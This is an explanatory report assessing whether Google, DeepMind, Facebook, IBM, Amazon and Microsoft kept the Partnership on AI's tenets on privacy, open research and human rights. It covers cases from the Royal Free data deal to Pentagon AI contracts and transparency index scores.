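The first item under tenet six commits members to "working to protect the privacy and security of individuals". DeepMind was already in trouble over privacy when the founders published the tenets. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had begun giving DeepMind patient records to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law by handing over data on about 1.6 million patients. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not properly informed patients, who would not have expected their records to be used this way.

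The ruling was against the hospital, not DeepMind. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, replied that DeepMind had only processed the data on the trust's instructions. But they admitted that the company had seen Streams as a tool for clinicians, "rather than something that needed to be accountable to" patients and the public. Under tenet four, AI developers should be accountable to a broad range of people, and Suleyman was interim co-chair of the Partnership when it published that tenet.

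This was probably not a breach of the privacy item. The transfer began almost a year before the tenets existed, and DeepMind had started to change its practices by the time they appeared. In 2016 it replaced the original contract with a much more detailed one, and it published its later contracts with other hospitals.

In October 2017 medConfidential (2017), a British campaign group for medical privacy, wrote to the Partnership's civil society members and accused DeepMind of misleading journalists and the public. The group had asked DeepMind whether anyone had ever fed Royal Free data to an AI system, and considered the answers evasive. It asked the members, "Are these the actions you expect from corporate Partners?" The tenets gave them little basis for a reply. Under tenet two the Partnership promised to answer questions about its own work, but none of the eight tenets clearly required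 a company to answer questions about its products.

A patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024 (Claims Journal, *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal*, 2024). Prismall sued for everyone at once, so the court had to consider the weakest claim any patient in the group could have. The result does not clear the companies, because the judges expressly left open whether individual patients had valid claims (Court of Appeal, *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, 2024).

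The case against Facebook is stronger. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had shared people's data with apps their friends used, even when those people had chosen stricter settings, and that some of this sharing continued until at least June 2018. It also alleged that when a developer broke Facebook's rules, the company often considered whether it made money from that developer in deciding on punishment.

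Most of this had little to do with AI, the subject of tenet six, but one allegation concerned face recognition. According to the FTC, Facebook updated its data policy in April 2018 to suggest that users would have to turn face recognition on, although it was already on by default for tens of millions of them. If the FTC was right, Facebook breached the tenet, because a company that misleads people about whether it is scanning their faces is not "working to protect" their privacy, even though that wording requires only effort.

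Facebook settled, so no court tested the allegations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded by promising major changes to how the company built products. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Both dissenters thought it too lenient, so the split does not suggest that the case was weak.

### Papers that Google wanted changed

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 over a paper on the social effects of AI, a subject the open research tenet plainly covers. Four of the paper's six authors worked at Google. It examined the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the paper's concerns: the models use a lot of energy, absorb racist and sexist language from data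 too large to check, draw effort away from other kinds of research, and produce text convincing enough to mislead people.

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that it ignored relevant research, including recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review. He said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and Fortune (2020) reported that managers had objected to a message she had sent to colleagues.

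Dean's explanation is possible, since any research organisation may reject a weak paper. But the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the research that Dean thought was missing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The paper appeared in March 2021, so Google did not manage to suppress it. This episode alone does not settle whether Google broke the tenet.

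There is less doubt about a review process that Google had introduced earlier that year. According to a Reuters investigation that appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects, including bias in Google's services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

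One of those papers was about software that recommends videos and other content. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had warned of disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version instead described how such systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and it no longer mentioned YouTube or any other Google product. After Google reviewed another paper, about language models that reveal personal data and copyrighted text, its authors removed a discussion of the legal risks.

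This breached the open research tenet on any ordinary reading. Reuters relied on internal correspondence as well as interviews, and Google declined to comment. Dean had pointed out that Google's researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, so the company allowed a great deal of such work. But outsiders most need Google's scientists to be candid about Google's own products, because nobody else can study them as closely.

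DeepMind's tighter publication rules in 2025 are a weaker case, even though they seem to have restricted more research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish and was meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Iris.ai's chief executive, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, feared that DeepMind would no longer release work like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. The tenet never promised such releases, because AlphaFold is a scientific tool rather than research on the effects of AI.

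The scientists' other complaints relate more closely to the tenet. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats their claim that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind had also blocked papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. Whether a security flaw counts as a social implication of AI depends on the flaw. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. Blocking the papers is harder to reconcile with tenet eight, on a culture of openness among AI scientists, but members promised only to "strive" for that culture.

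### Weapons, surveillance and the Pentagon

From the first day, readers were unsure what the human rights clause covered. SiliconANGLE (2016) wondered that day whether it ruled out working with government surveillance agencies.

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google ended its involvement and published its own principles. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Outsiders could check the weapons promise far more easily than the human rights clause, because it specified a product that Google would not make.

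In February 2025 Google removed both promises, which had been its most precise public account of what it would refuse to do. Asked why, a spokesperson referred AFP to a blog post in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help to support national security (AFP, in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). The removal did not breach the human rights clause, which does not ban weapons as such, and Google's revised principles still refer to international law and human rights.

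Soon afterwards, in July 2025, Google signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the American armed forces, as did three other AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The prototypes were meant for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform powered by Google's Gemini models. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million daily users, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

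On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the eight, but not Meta or IBM. Meta had already opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024.

A company could keep to a "lawful use" contract while supplying AI for something the human rights clause obliges it to oppose. The clause covers international conventions and human rights, whereas an American official deciding what is lawful may look mainly to American law. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Warren (2026) also complained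 that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of the contracts.

Google's agreement reportedly restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and requires appropriate human oversight and control of both. This account comes from EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), which draws on reporting by the BBC and The Information. Google told the BBC that it checks government contracts against its AI principles and acceptable use rules.

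Several DeepMind researchers did not find this reassuring. Alex Turner left over the deal. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a campaign inside the company to stop it. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch followed in October 2026. Liguori objected to Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a BBC story, Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. If Kirsch is right, Google has given up the most obvious means of opposing a use that violates human rights.

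None of this proves a breach, because the records needed to trace a particular violation to a founding company's AI are classified or heavily redacted. The resignations are evidence of what well-informed employees thought of the risk, but those who left have not publicly identified a violation that Google's models contributed to.

### Business the companies gave up

IBM did more than the human rights clause strictly required. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Krishna also opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

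IBM gave up little, because face recognition brought it little revenue. The phrase "general-purpose" also left the company some freedom to keep working on face recognition. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform for the British government, including software that matches faces. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose face recognition and that the system was not for mass surveillance. That reply is consistent with the wording of Krishna's letter, though many readers would have expected IBM to stay out of such work.

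Two days after Krishna's letter, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service, saying it wanted to give Congress time to write rules. It extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. The pause restricted sales to an important customer, but Amazon did not accept that police use had violated anyone's rights. The pause is consistent with the clause but does not show that Amazon recognised a duty under it. On 11 June, Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police until there was a federal law.

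Microsoft provided the best example of a company acting against an existing customer. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

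Microsoft put "opposing" into practice by investigating a credible report and withdrawing the service. As recently as May, however, it had said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, and it learned from journalists what the customer was doing. It also continued other work with the Israeli government. Reporters will find it much harder to learn how soldiers use AI under the Pentagon agreements, because that use takes place on a classified network.

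### Companies' scores for transparency and promises

Two research projects score many companies against the same list, which avoids the problem of picking cases. Neither scores companies on the tenets, so their results can serve as a proxy only for the few tenets that overlap with what they score.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclosed, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models. The average was about 41, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. The researchers changed many of the questions between editions, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much companies' behaviour changed.

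| Founding company | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Microsoft | 62 | Not scored |

IBM had the highest score of the 13 companies on the index in 2025, while Meta lost almost half of its points. The index is a reasonable proxy for compliance with tenet eight, on openness, though that tenet concerns openness among scientists rather than towards the public. It is a poorer proxy for compliance with the interpretability tenet because, as with ABOUT ML, good documentation does not explain a model's individual answers. It does not measure compliance with the human rights clause.

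Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined more directly whether companies keep their word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* they scored the 16 signatories on eight commitments from 2023. The signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, which signed in 2024. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available marks. OpenAI, which is not a founding company, scored highest, with 83%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

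The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security for its models would also score zero. The results are most relevant to two parts of the tenets. The White House commitment to research the risks AI poses to society resembles the open research tenet, and the commitments on testing and security resemble tenet six's promise that AI will be reliable and secure. None of the eight commitments corresponds to the human rights clause.

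### Whether the tenets made a difference

The cases are a poor sample of how the founding companies behaved. Journalists, regulators or employees made most of the accusations public, and Google and DeepMind appear so often partly because their staff leak documents and resign in protest. A company whose employees keep quiet may look better than it deserves. The companies announced most of the good conduct themselves, but a firm that turns down a contract on ethical grounds may never mention it.

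It is even harder to tell whether the tenets influenced anyone. Nobody can observe how these companies would have acted without them, and the companies' decisions usually have other explanations. Krishna based IBM's decision on the company's own principles and made it during nationwide protests against police violence. Microsoft acted after a newspaper investigation. Protests by Google's employees led to the 2018 pledge. The tenets could still have helped, for instance by giving a cautious executive something to cite in a meeting, but the public record contains no clear example.

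The Partnership has no procedure for settling such questions, and Access Now resigned in 2020 partly because it saw no change in the companies. A newer set of voluntary commitments does provide for outside checks. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six include the Partnership founders Google and Meta, but not Amazon, IBM or Microsoft.

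The tenets set no deadline and provided for no auditor. In January 2027, anyone will be able to check whether Google and Meta have hired auditors, whereas outsiders could not check most of the promises of 2016. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors may examine and publish. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
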